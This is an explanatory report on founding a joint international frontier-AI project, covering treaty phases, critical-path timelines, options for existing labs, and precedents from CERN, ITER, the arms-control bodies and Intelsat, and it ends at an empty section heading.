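# Starting a joint international AI project: phases, timelines and the fate of existing labs

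## What a joint AI project must set up before it can work

A joint AI project is an effort by several governments to develop frontier AI together, in one laboratory, in a network of sites or through contractors. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and private companies have built almost all of them so far. Supporters often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) briefly describes it as a scientific megaproject that brings frontier training runs into one facility. Nearly all versions are still only proposals, but Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed on a joint laboratory with more than €1 billion of initial funding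 and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027.

### What a frontier model takes

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, describes two stages of training. Pretraining produces a raw language model from text, and reinforcement learning then teaches that model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

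Chips alone do not get a government very far. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it, researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli borrows a simple formula for this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

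Suppose a new project had ten times a rival's research compute and a tenth of its research labour. The formula gives 0.1^0.55 × 10^0.45, or about 0.8, so the project would improve its methods more slowly than the rival. The model is too rough to rely on at such extreme ratios, but it shows why a large hardware budget cannot replace a research team.

The team also needs training data and the know-how that comes from learning which methods work and which waste a month of computing. Companies guard this know-how closely. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers,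 a group that would include a joint project starting from nothing.

A joint project must also protect its models from theft. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5, and only SL4 and SL5 are meant to withstand a determined state. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even SL3. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes what the top levels would mean for staff: cramped rooms without windows, no personal devices, intrusive vetting and, at many government sites, a rule that employees must be citizens. He expects this to hurt recruitment and slow research. A citizenship rule would be especially unsuitable for a project whose staff come from a dozen countries.

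### Why anyone wants to do this jointly

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes the fullest case for a joint project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Brundage argues that the world's best security engineer and best safety researcher each help only one company at present, and perhaps not the one with the most capable AI. A single project with a clear lead could slow down when safety required it, whereas companies in a close race cannot. Brundage also argues that if superhuman AI puts everyone at risk, neither a company that answers to its shareholders nor a government that answers to one nation has the legitimacy to build it.

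Belfield gives more practical reasons for a joint project. The machines and factories that produce advanced chips are mostly in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so even the United States needs other countries' cooperation. Partners can also share the cost. Forethought, a research group, thinks the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all economically useful thinking work) might grow into a de facto world government. In that case, it would rather have a coalition of democracies in charge than one state.

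The same fear of concentrated power is also an argument against a joint project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would be bad because it would put too much power in one place. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state, and that creating it would take "perhaps unprecedented" coordination. This fear also affects timing, because the remedies for concentrated power are votes, vetoes and inspection rights, which diplomats argue over longest.

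### From the political decision to the first training run

If governments found the project by treaty, the steps run in this order:

1. **Political decision.** Leaders agree that they want a project and tell officials to negotiate one.
2. **Negotiation.** Officials settle who belongs, who votes, who pays, who owns the models and what happens to existing labs.
3. **Signature.** Governments sign the finished text. For a treaty of this weight, signature normally does not yet bind them to carry it out.
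4. **Ratification.** Each state formally consents to be bound, which is how the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines the term. Many governments need a vote in parliament first.
5. **Entry into force.** The treaty becomes binding, usually once a set number of states have ratified it.
6. **Site and budget.** The new governing council chooses a location, makes an agreement with the host country and approves the money.
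7. **Hiring.** The project recruits a director, researchers, engineers and security staff, and vets them.
8. **Computers.** The project buys or rents chips and gets them running in a data centre with enough electricity.
9. **First training run.** The project begins to train a model of frontier size.

Some of these steps have to wait for others. Parliaments can't ratify a text until diplomats finish writing it, and training can't begin without chips. But officials can survey sites during the negotiation, and recruiters can hire staff during construction. Starting early matters most for buying chips. Belfield points out that other buyers will already have ordered the current generation while governments are still planning, so the project would have to commit in advance to buying the next generation.

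Brundage would start smaller still, without waiting for a treaty. One company would put 1% of its compute into the common effort, a second would match it, the first would raise its share to 3%, and so on. Larger promises would take effect only once enough others had made them. The partners would work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research, before pooling their efforts to build more capable models, so a late first training run would be partly deliberate.

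Project managers call the longest chain of steps that must follow one another the critical path. It sets the shortest possible start-up time, meaning the time from the political decision to the first frontier-scale training run. The figures in this example are invented:

| Step | Months | Can begin after |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, up to signature | 9 | political decision |
| Ratification, up to entry into force | 15 | signature |
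| Site and budget | 4 | entry into force |
| Hiring | 12 | site and budget |
| Computers | 20 | site and budget |

The steps take 60 months if done one after another, but hiring can overlap with the work on computers, which cuts the total to 9 + 15 + 4 + 20 = 48 months. This chain is the critical path, so saving a month on ratification or the data centre would bring the first training run forward by a month. Hiring is not on the critical path, so the run would start no sooner even if every post were filled in six months.

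### Starting before the treaty is in force

The obvious target in that example is the 15 months in which everyone waits for parliaments. States have two common ways to use them.

Signatories can create an interim body, meaning a temporary council, preparatory commission or secretariat that works until the permanent organisation exists. They often do this through a resolution adopted with the treaty. An interim body can compare sites, draft staff rules and the first budget, and talk to chip suppliers. Since the treaty does not yet bind anyone, the body has only the money and authority that governments choose to give it.

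Provisional application goes further, because the signatories agree to apply the treaty, or chosen parts of it, before it enters into force. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty or part of it applies provisionally if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. A state can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless the treaty or the states' agreement provides otherwise.

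The UN International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) gives urgency and the wish to build trust as typical reasons for applying a treaty before it enters into force. States can apply only part of a treaty this way, including clauses that create a monitoring body, which can then start work. Provisional application can also begin very quickly, as it did when the European Union and the United Kingdom concluded their post-Brexit trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally two days later.

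That agreement, however, did not require anyone to build a laboratory. The Commission stresses that provisional application does not let states bypass domestic procedures, and that national law may limit it. Funding is the likely obstacle for a joint AI project, because a government that can let a council meet may still need a parliamentary vote before paying that council a billion dollars. States can also leave simply by giving notice, which will make a chip supplier or host country hesitate to commit for years.

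If the signatories do overcome this, they can save a lot of time. Suppose, in the invented example, that an interim body can choose the site, spend money and hire from the day of signature. The computers are then ready after 9 + 4 + 20 = 33 months instead of 48. Ratification proceeds in parallel and ends in month 24, without delaying the computers.

### What happens to the labs that already exist

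A few companies already have most of what a new project lacks. A proposal can leave their labs running, contract work to them, merge them into the project or close them. The choice determines how much the project has to build itself, and each option affects the people and property involved very differently.

| | Staff | Model weights | Chips | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave running** | Stay, unless the project outbids their employer | Remain with the company | Remain with the company; the project finds its own | Keep the business and gain a state-backed rival |
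| **Contract** | Stay on the company's payroll, under the project's security rules | New models can belong to the project, older ones to the company | The company rents out its own or runs the project's | Earn fees, and perhaps a share of later profits |
| **Merge** | Move to the project and need something in place of their company shares | Pass to the project | Pass to the project | Need a buyout or a stake in the project |
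| **Close** | Lose their frontier jobs; some may join the project | Need a guarded store, or deletion | Go to other uses, a buyer or the project | Lose the frontier business, with or without compensation |

Leaving the existing labs alone is the least demanding option. Brundage wants the joint project to rely on private companies' strengths rather than replace them. But the project must then, at first, catch up with rivals that already have everything it still has to set up, and only after overtaking them does it gain the breathing room that was a main reason for pooling efforts.

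Contracting existing companies avoids much of the start-up problem. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the new organisation hires one or more companies to develop AGI and owns the resulting models. Companies may buy shares in the organisation but get no votes. Members need its approval for any other training run above 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations). In the invented example, a contractor with a working data centre might cut the computer step to 6 months and hiring to 2. Staff would then be ready in month 15 and chips in month 19, but the project would have to wait for ratification in month 24. Applying the treaty provisionally before ratification could save up to five more months, provided this covered the training run itself.

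A merger would give the project the companies' know-how and staff, if the staff agreed to come. Compulsion looks unpromising to Belfield because nationalising the American companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition. He would instead give the joint project priority access to the newest chips, and perhaps later exclusive access, until the companies preferred joining to building smaller models outside it.

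Existing labs would normally close as part of a moratorium, a ban on some kind of AI development, with a period for winding down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that if states created a global project, everyone outside it would remain under the original restrictions. If the labs close before the project is ready, frontier development stops until it is, which some people would welcome and investors would fight. The labs could instead stay open until the project is ready, but they could then keep building during the months it takes to start up.

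Months spent on setup matter more than they used to, because AI development may be speeding up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported in September 2026 that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Belfield's paper describes four institutions, including a joint project, and he thought that building them might take "years or decades". A project that takes years to start may arrive after the AI it was meant to govern. Whether any proposal can avoid this depends on how much of the critical path it can remove.

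## CERN, ITER and treaty bodies that started work early

CERN, whose name many AI proposals borrow, saved considerable time by starting early. Its builders began digging near Geneva on 17 May 1954, four months before its treaty came into force, using staff, designs and money that a temporary council had gathered over the previous two years. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski (1961), a physicist who led one of the planning groups, could find no other international scientific body that had such a head start when it legally came into existence.

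### How CERN began before its treaty did

After the Second World War, European physicists wanted large accelerators, machines that drive particles to high energies and smash them into targets. No single European country seemed willing to pay for a state-of-the-art one. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, to support regional laboratories. Governments normally send official experts to talks on international projects, but Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, picked the consultants himself and had them report to him personally. So when UNESCO called governments together in Paris in December 1951, the physicists had already worked out what to build and how to begin.

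They proposed two accelerators. One would be as powerful as any in the world, and the other would be a smaller, more conventional machine that could start experiments early and keep the partners working together while the larger one was built. They also wanted a provisional organisation to plan both machines, which they thought would need 12 to 18 months and at most $250,000.

Nine governments signed an agreement to create a provisional council on 15 February 1952, and Belgium and Norway followed that spring. According to the text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst houdende de instelling van een Raad van vertegenwoordigers van Europese Staten* (1952), the agreement needed only five states to accept it and promise a combined $100,000 before it took effect. That took eleven weeks. States that had signed but not yet ratified could sit on the council and join in all its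 work. Germany promised $35,000, Italy $25,000, and the Netherlands and Yugoslavia $10,000 each. France and Sweden paid in their own currencies, while Denmark lent the council Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Britain stayed an observer, though Kowarski records that it also sent money.

The council met on 5 May 1952, three days after the agreement took effect. CERN's *Early beginnings* describes how it appointed its first five officials at that meeting and invited governments to offer sites by the end of July. Most of the senior staff worked part-time, and they and their deputies lived in seven different countries. Under them, four groups divided up the work:

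- The first group prepared the smaller accelerator, a synchrocyclotron, in enough detail for contracts to go out as soon as someone had the power to sign them.
- A second group designed the large one, a proton synchrotron.
- Kowarski's group compared sites and planned the buildings, workshops and financial rules.
- Bohr's group did theoretical work and trained young physicists, neither of which had to wait for a new machine.

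In October 1952 the council chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris. The canton of Geneva then held a referendum, and over 70% of voters approved the laboratory.

Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953, and the ratifications it needed took another 15 months. The provisional council would have expired in November 1953, so the states had signed a supplementary agreement on 30 June to prolong it. Although the council's legal job was still to plan, it moved staff to Geneva, hired an architect, opened workshops at the airport and started excavating. Kowarski concedes that all this would have been a "waste of money and effort" if ratification had failed. Young engineers gave up secure jobs at home, relying on a moral commitment.

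The governments paid for this work through extra contributions, which the council requested in growing amounts from July 1953. By September 1954 the council had 120 staff and had spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs since its first meeting, less than 3% of the 130 million francs its planners expected the permanent laboratory to cost over its first seven years. The convention entered into force on 29 September 1954, eight days before the new council first met. During those eight days, the secretary general, Edoardo Amaldi, was solely responsible for everything CERN owned.

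CERN's synchrocyclotron first ran in August 1957 and its proton synchrotron in November 1959. The provisional council worked for 29 months before the convention came into force. If that work had waited for the convention and taken just as long, the first accelerator would have started in about January 1960. It is hard to say how much time the early start saved, but 29 months is an upper bound, because a permanent organisation with full-time staff and a proper budget would probably have planned faster.

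### What became of Europe's national laboratories

CERN did not absorb or close any national laboratory. Some experts had wanted to build it around an existing national centre, most of all Copenhagen, but the governments preferred a new site that would belong to all of them. The Copenhagen laboratory housed CERN's theorists until Geneva had buildings for them, and laboratories in Liverpool and Uppsala trained experimental physicists for it. National accelerator programmes also continued, and West Germany founded a new accelerator laboratory, DESY, in Hamburg in 1959.

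The choice of subject made this coexistence much easier. Kowarski explains that atomic energy attracted both public money and secrecy in those years. The founders therefore chose high-energy physics, which was close enough to atomic energy to interest governments but far enough from uranium fission for them to share it. All members could have the provisional council's plans and drawings for free.

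CERN got help from its main competitor, the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven invented strong focusing, a way of arranging magnets that keeps a beam narrow and makes much higher energies affordable. They discussed it openly with the CERN team, which used it in the proton synchrotron and finished before Brookhaven completed a similar machine. AI companies guard their know-how closely and are unlikely to share it as freely.

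### ITER's quick treaty and slow reactor

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together at Cadarache in southern France. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy.

ITER began as a joint fusion project that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to President Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Engineers from the Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan drew up a concept between 1988 and 1990 and a full engineering design between 1992 and 1998. The partners then balked at the price. The United States left in 1999 and returned in 2003, while the others had the engineers design a smaller reactor at about half the cost. The engineers finished that design in July 2001. The preamble of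 the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) describes the design as already detailed and complete.

Founding the organisation took another five years. By December 2003 the choice of site had narrowed to Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. The European Union, Russia and China supported the French site, and Japan, South Korea and the United States supported the Japanese one. The deadlock lasted 18 months, until Japan gave way in June 2005 in return for the right to nominate the first director general, an outsized share of jobs and contracts, and research facilities in Japan that Europe would help to fund.

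ITER's seven members signed the agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, along with a separate arrangement to apply it provisionally. An interim council met straight after the ceremony. From then on the organisation could operate provisionally, according to *Nations Sign Nuclear Fusion Reactor Pact* (2006). The arrangement, which the European Commission (2006) attached to a decision taken a few days earlier, covered practical matters such as taxation and immigration. It also required compliance with French safety and licensing law, so starting early did not exempt the project from the nuclear regulator.

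China was the last member to ratify the ITER agreement, which entered into force in October 2007, according to the EU's research news service CORDIS. Ratification took 11 months, during which the organisation could hire and prepare.

The reactor is very late. In 2006 the members expected it to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016. Under the schedule that ITER's management announced in July 2024, research operation begins in 2034, nearly half a century after the Geneva summit, and the reactor starts using its full fusion fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, in 2039. The 2016 and 2034 dates are not quite comparable, because the reactor should be much more complete in 2034 than was planned for 2016.

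Diplomacy caused most of the 64-month delay between the completion of ITER's design in July 2001 and the signing of the agreement in November 2006. The dispute over the site took up 18 of those months. The United States had left the project earlier, mostly because of money.

Shared manufacture has slowed ITER's construction. According to a 2006 US diplomatic message, published by Scoop in *Cablegate*, members would provide most of the hardware as finished parts instead of paying ITER to buy it. This gives each member's industry contracts and know-how. Five of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, come from Europe and four from South Korea. Europe needed three companies for the work and completed its last sector only in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Dividing the work this way also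 makes it hard to part with a member. Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reports.

ITER's engineering problems would have troubled a single owner too. In 2022 ITER disclosed that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the reactor's thermal shields. It also found that the edges of some vessel sectors were the wrong shape for welding, which was partly a result of shared manufacture. In 2023 workers had to lift an installed module back out of the pit. *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes the next big job, in which twelve robots must weld the nine sectors together without warping the ring.

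Assembly has gone better lately. ITER installed the sixth of nine modules almost six months ahead of its current schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November 2026, with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side. The last two are expected by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

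ITER has not absorbed any national programme either. The neighbouring French nuclear research centre remains separate, and France's research minister announced a ten-year national fusion strategy during a visit to ITER in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026). The national facility that came closest to being displaced was Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The US government proposed closing it in the 2013 budget while requesting more money for ITER, and it ran for the last time in 2016. A joint project can therefore displace a national laboratory funded from the same budget, even if no treaty mentions closing it.

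### Chemical weapons: preparing inspectors for a treaty not yet in force

CERN and ITER only had to build things, on land that a willing host provided. A body that inspects other people's factories needs more legal power, and two arms control treaties show how much an interim secretariat can do without that power.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and its preparatory commission began work in The Hague on 8 February, according to Stock's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The convention would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The commission planned its staffing around this rule, with a core secretariat of 123 posts from the start and 106 more to be added on the 65th ratification. That ratification could in principle have come in July 1994, but it came 27 months later, on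 31 October 1996.

The secretariat made good use of the time before the convention entered into force. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the permanent body that took over from the Preparatory Commission. OPCW's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) lists about 15,000 pieces of equipment, a working laboratory and a new headquarters under construction. The commission began training 148 future inspectors in January 1997. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and inspections started in June. Had recruitment and training started only in April, the first inspections would have come months later.

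The Netherlands, the host country, lent the secretariat an office building free of charge and paid for its upkeep. But in April 1997, 97 other signatories still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders, out of a budget of 30.4 million, for the expansion that the 65th ratification had triggered.

The commission also struggled to settle disputes. It took every decision by consensus, so a single government could block one, and its final report has a section on unresolved issues, including some about how to verify compliance. Its agreements were only recommendations. According to the Acronym Institute, the first conference of member states, in May 1997, had to approve the commission's draft decisions and deal with the issues it had left open. Although 117 signatories attended, only the 80 states that had ratified before the convention entered into force could take part in those decisions. A government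 that has helped write the rules for years can therefore lose its say when they become binding if it has not yet ratified the treaty.

### The test ban: thirty years of provisional work

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. It can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when it was negotiated. Nine have not yet done so, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. They include the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. As of September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

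The signatories had prepared for some delay by creating a commission in November 1996. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) made it an international organisation with the power to conclude agreements, hire staff and make capital investments. All signatories must contribute, whether or not they have ratified, and a state that falls a year behind on payments normally loses its vote. When consensus fails, the commission can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, which is an improvement on the chemical weapons commission. Even so, *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reports that the test-ban commission's first meeting broke up after three days without agreement on a budget, a structure or staff. The secretariat opened in Vienna four months later.

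Since then the commission has built most of a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. The treaty calls for 321 stations that detect explosions or sample the air for radioactivity, plus 16 laboratories. By mid-2025 the commission had installed 301 of the stations (CTBTO, 2025). The resolution allows it to run the network provisionally. The network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared.

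The commission cannot, however, carry out inspections until the treaty is in force. Until then it may write an inspection manual, buy equipment and train inspectors. Its inspectors hold exercises, and Namibia agreed to host a large one in 2026. The commission also depends on each host country's cooperation. CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* reports that only 42 of the 89 states with monitoring sites have agreements in force that govern its work there. The commission is also short of money. In August 2026 the EU complained of unpaid contributions and a budget frozen in nominal terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

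An interim secretariat for a joint AI project could therefore do most of what a laboratory needs, including hiring researchers, leasing a data centre and training models, if governments paid. It could not order a company to stop training or enter a data centre against the owner's wishes, unless a government used its national law to help. A plan can start building a new laboratory at signature or earlier, but any part that involves closing or inspecting existing laboratories must wait until the treaty enters into force.

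### The intervals compared

In this table, "decision" means the UNESCO meeting of December 1951 for CERN and the choice of site in June 2005 for ITER. For the two arms control treaties, it means the day each opened for signature. The start date for each interim body is the date of its first meeting.

| | Decision to interim body (months) | Signature to force (months) | Force to first operation (months) |
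|---|---|---|---|
| **CERN** | 5 | 15 | 34 for the first accelerator, 62 for the second |
| **ITER** | 17, or 252 from the 1985 summit | 11 | about 320, if research starts in 2034 |
| **Chemical weapons** | 1 | 52 | 1 to 2, for inspections |
| **Test ban** | 2 | 362 so far | Not in force, but monitoring already runs |

The last column is a poor guide to how long a joint AI project would take to prepare its first training run. CERN and ITER had to invent much of what they built, and ITER's parts have no other use. An AI project could buy mass-produced chips and house them in a kind of building that companies already know how to construct. If it used a contractor's data centre, it might not have to build anything at first. ITER's 320 months are still a reason not to split one machine among many national suppliers, which governments might be tempted to do with data centres too.

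The legal intervals are more useful, because the time parliaments take to ratify doesn't depend on how complex the machine is. These intervals vary widely, and the rule for entry into force seems to explain part of the difference. CERN's provisional council needed only five states and $100,000, and it had its mandate in eleven weeks. The chemical weapons treaty needed any 65 states and took more than four years. The test ban needs 44 particular states, each of which can block it, and is still not in force after thirty years. Four cases can't prove much, and ITER doesn't fit the pattern well, since all seven members had to ratify and did so within eleven months. But they had already spent years on a design and a site, and none of them had to give up a weapon. The founders of a joint AI project would do well to require few ratifications and to avoid making any particular state's ratification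 essential. However, a project without the United States would lack most of the leading companies, so US participation may be essential even if the treaty doesn't require it.

CERN's cheap start would also be hard to copy. Its provisional council needed under 3% of the expected seven-year cost because early work on an accelerator is mostly drawing and calculation. Governments could risk that amount without a binding treaty. An interim body for AI could choose a site and recruit a team with 3% of its budget, but it would have to wait to buy chips. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that spent its first years under interim agreements, is a closer match for a project that must buy expensive hardware at once.

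The biggest difference is that delay would do more harm to a joint AI project than to CERN or ITER. CERN's proton synchrotron still runs as a feeder for larger machines, and ITER will be useful in 2034 if nobody has built anything better by then. Their founders could leave national laboratories alone and take their time because no private company was about to finish the same machine first. A joint AI project that took 68 months from political decision to first operation, as CERN did, would begin training long after its competitors had replaced the models it set out to match.

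## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AGI

In August 1964 eleven countries founded Intelsat, which later built the first global network of communications satellites. Its first satellite was in orbit less than eight months later. An American company had ordered it before the founding agreement, and the members had postponed their hardest disputes to later talks. Forethought has proposed starting a joint AI project in much the same way, with an existing AI company as the contractor.

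### An American company goes first

In May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy promised Congress a global satellite system along with a moon landing. The United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites, and it wanted a quick victory. It also wanted to head off AT&T, which handled almost all overseas telephone calls from the US and was planning its own satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), AT&T's design needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served the busy routes to Europe. The government wanted to reach developing countries as well, partly to keep them from turning communist.

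Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act on 31 August 1962. The act authorised a new private company, COMSAT, to represent the United States in a satellite system that it would build with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies got half of COMSAT's shares and the public got the other half. Each group elected six of the fifteen directors, and the president appointed the other three. AT&T thus lost the chance to run its own satellite network but became a large shareholder in COMSAT, with nearly 2.9 million of the 10 million shares. In 1965 AT&T agreed to sell its ground station in Maine to COMSAT.

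The US government committed itself to an international system without consulting any other government. European governments spent much of 1963 deciding how to respond. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they did not have the technology. Meanwhile, according to its chronology (COMSAT, 1978), COMSAT set itself up with a $5 million line of credit and ordered a satellite and a backup from Hughes Aircraft on 16 April 1964. In June it raised about $196 million by selling shares, two months before the governments signed their agreement.

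The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) made COMSAT's work part of the joint project and named COMSAT as manager. It kept the Hughes contract in force without requiring the tenders and committee approval that later large contracts would need. Each new member had four weeks to pay its share of what COMSAT had already spent and expected to spend in the next six months. COMSAT's lenders and shareholders bore the financial risk of Intelsat's early work, whereas governments bore that risk at CERN. The partners reimbursed COMSAT once they joined.

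The agreement needed only two governments' signatures to enter into force, so it took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. A government that still needed approval at home could apply it provisionally, or send an observer without a vote for up to nine months.

Hughes's satellite, Early Bird, was launched on 6 April 1965 and began commercial service on 28 June, 34 months after the Act. That was half the time CERN took from political decision to first operation. Ordering the satellite before the governments signed the treaty explains only a small part of the difference. Hughes needed just under twelve months from order to launch, and the governments signed four months after the order, so waiting for the treaty would have delayed the launch by about four months. Intelsat saved more time because, unlike CERN, it had no ratification period.

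Early Bird could carry only 240 telephone calls or one television channel, and just five countries had access to it at first. The agreement aimed for basic global coverage by late 1967. After several launch and motor failures, Intelsat reached full coverage on 1 July 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### Control now, renegotiation later

Forethought gives two reasons, besides American haste, why the talks went quickly. The United States kept the number of parties small by leaving out the UN and developing countries, and the Europeans reduced it further by negotiating as a bloc. The governments also agreed only on interim terms. The Americans would control Intelsat in its early years, when members had to choose the type of satellite, and in return they promised to negotiate definitive terms later. Everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then, so US negotiators tried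 to make the interim period last as long as possible.

Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the governments estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial US share at 60.1%, but the agreement's annex lists 61.0%. The annex's figure is more consistent with the guaranteed US minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports. Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. A US share of 61.0% could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, while a share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%.

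Ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and COMSAT's fee, needed at least 12.5 votes on top of the American ones. Canada, Japan and Australia, which the US had insisted on inviting, held 8.5 votes between them, so some European members also had to agree. But if members did not decide within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 for many choices about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The United States and those three allies could then outvote all of Europe. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

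Talks on the definitive terms opened in February 1969. The interim agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for them to take effect, but it carried no penalty for missing that date and stayed in force until it was replaced. Delegates agreed on a text only in May 1971. Two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the investment quotas, then had to accept it. The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years late and four years after the talks began.

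The allies got what they had waited for in United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). No member of the new board of governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. Substantive decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all the governors but three. The United States could therefore no longer make these decisions alone, and it could block one only if at least three other governors also withheld their votes. It accepted these terms even though it could have refused them, since the other members could not reach two-thirds of the quotas without it.

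COMSAT's role faded more slowly, as it kept managing the system under a contract that ran until 11 February 1979, more than fourteen years after Intelsat's founding. A contractor could likewise keep managing a joint AI project for years if it alone knows how the systems work, whatever the governments agree about votes.

### The draft treaty

Forethought published its "Intelsat for AGI" proposal in January 2026. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for governments to work from if political opinion suddenly shifts. In the series overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes most of this work as unfinished research that it does not plan to continue. The proposal's author writes in a footnote that they have grown more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary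 commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

Under the plan, a few democracies would first form a coalition, then strike a deal with the United States, and then invite everyone else. The nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. The plan leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership easier, but Taiwan could join later.

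The treaty would be interim, like the 1964 agreement. Definitive arrangements would replace it within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The draft defines AGI strictly, requiring among other things that it do the work more cheaply than people can. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AI had met that definition.

The contractor could be a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The organisation would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Contracting avoids the buyouts and staff transfers that would slow a merger, and governments can replace a contractor, at least in principle.

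Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. The organisation would sell 23% of the equity to later members in stages to help finance successive training runs. Selling in stages could raise more money if early models succeed. In a hypothetical example, a 5% stake would raise $50 billion if the project were worth $1 trillion, but $200 billion if it were worth $4 trillion.

The sums would still be far larger than Intelsat's. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Suppose the project paid for one such run and its shareholders contributed in proportion to their equity. Countries in good standing would hold 10% for free, so the other shareholders would have to cover their part. The United States would owe about $578 billion, the other founders together $167 billion and the later buyers $256 billion. Intelsat's members planned to spend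 $200 million in total. That is about $2 billion in today's money, a fraction of what Anthropic now spends on compute in one quarter. COMSAT's share sale had already raised more than the American part of the $200 million.

The draft also leaves out much of what made Intelsat quick. It has no rule on how many governments must ratify it before it enters into force, no interim body to act until then and no clause for taking over contracts a company has already signed. Without these, the project might have to wait for nine parliaments to ratify the treaty before it could hire anyone. They would be easy to add. For instance, the treaty could enter into force once the United States and one ally had ratified it, and later members could repay a company for chips it had ordered in the meantime.

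### Who could choose the contractor

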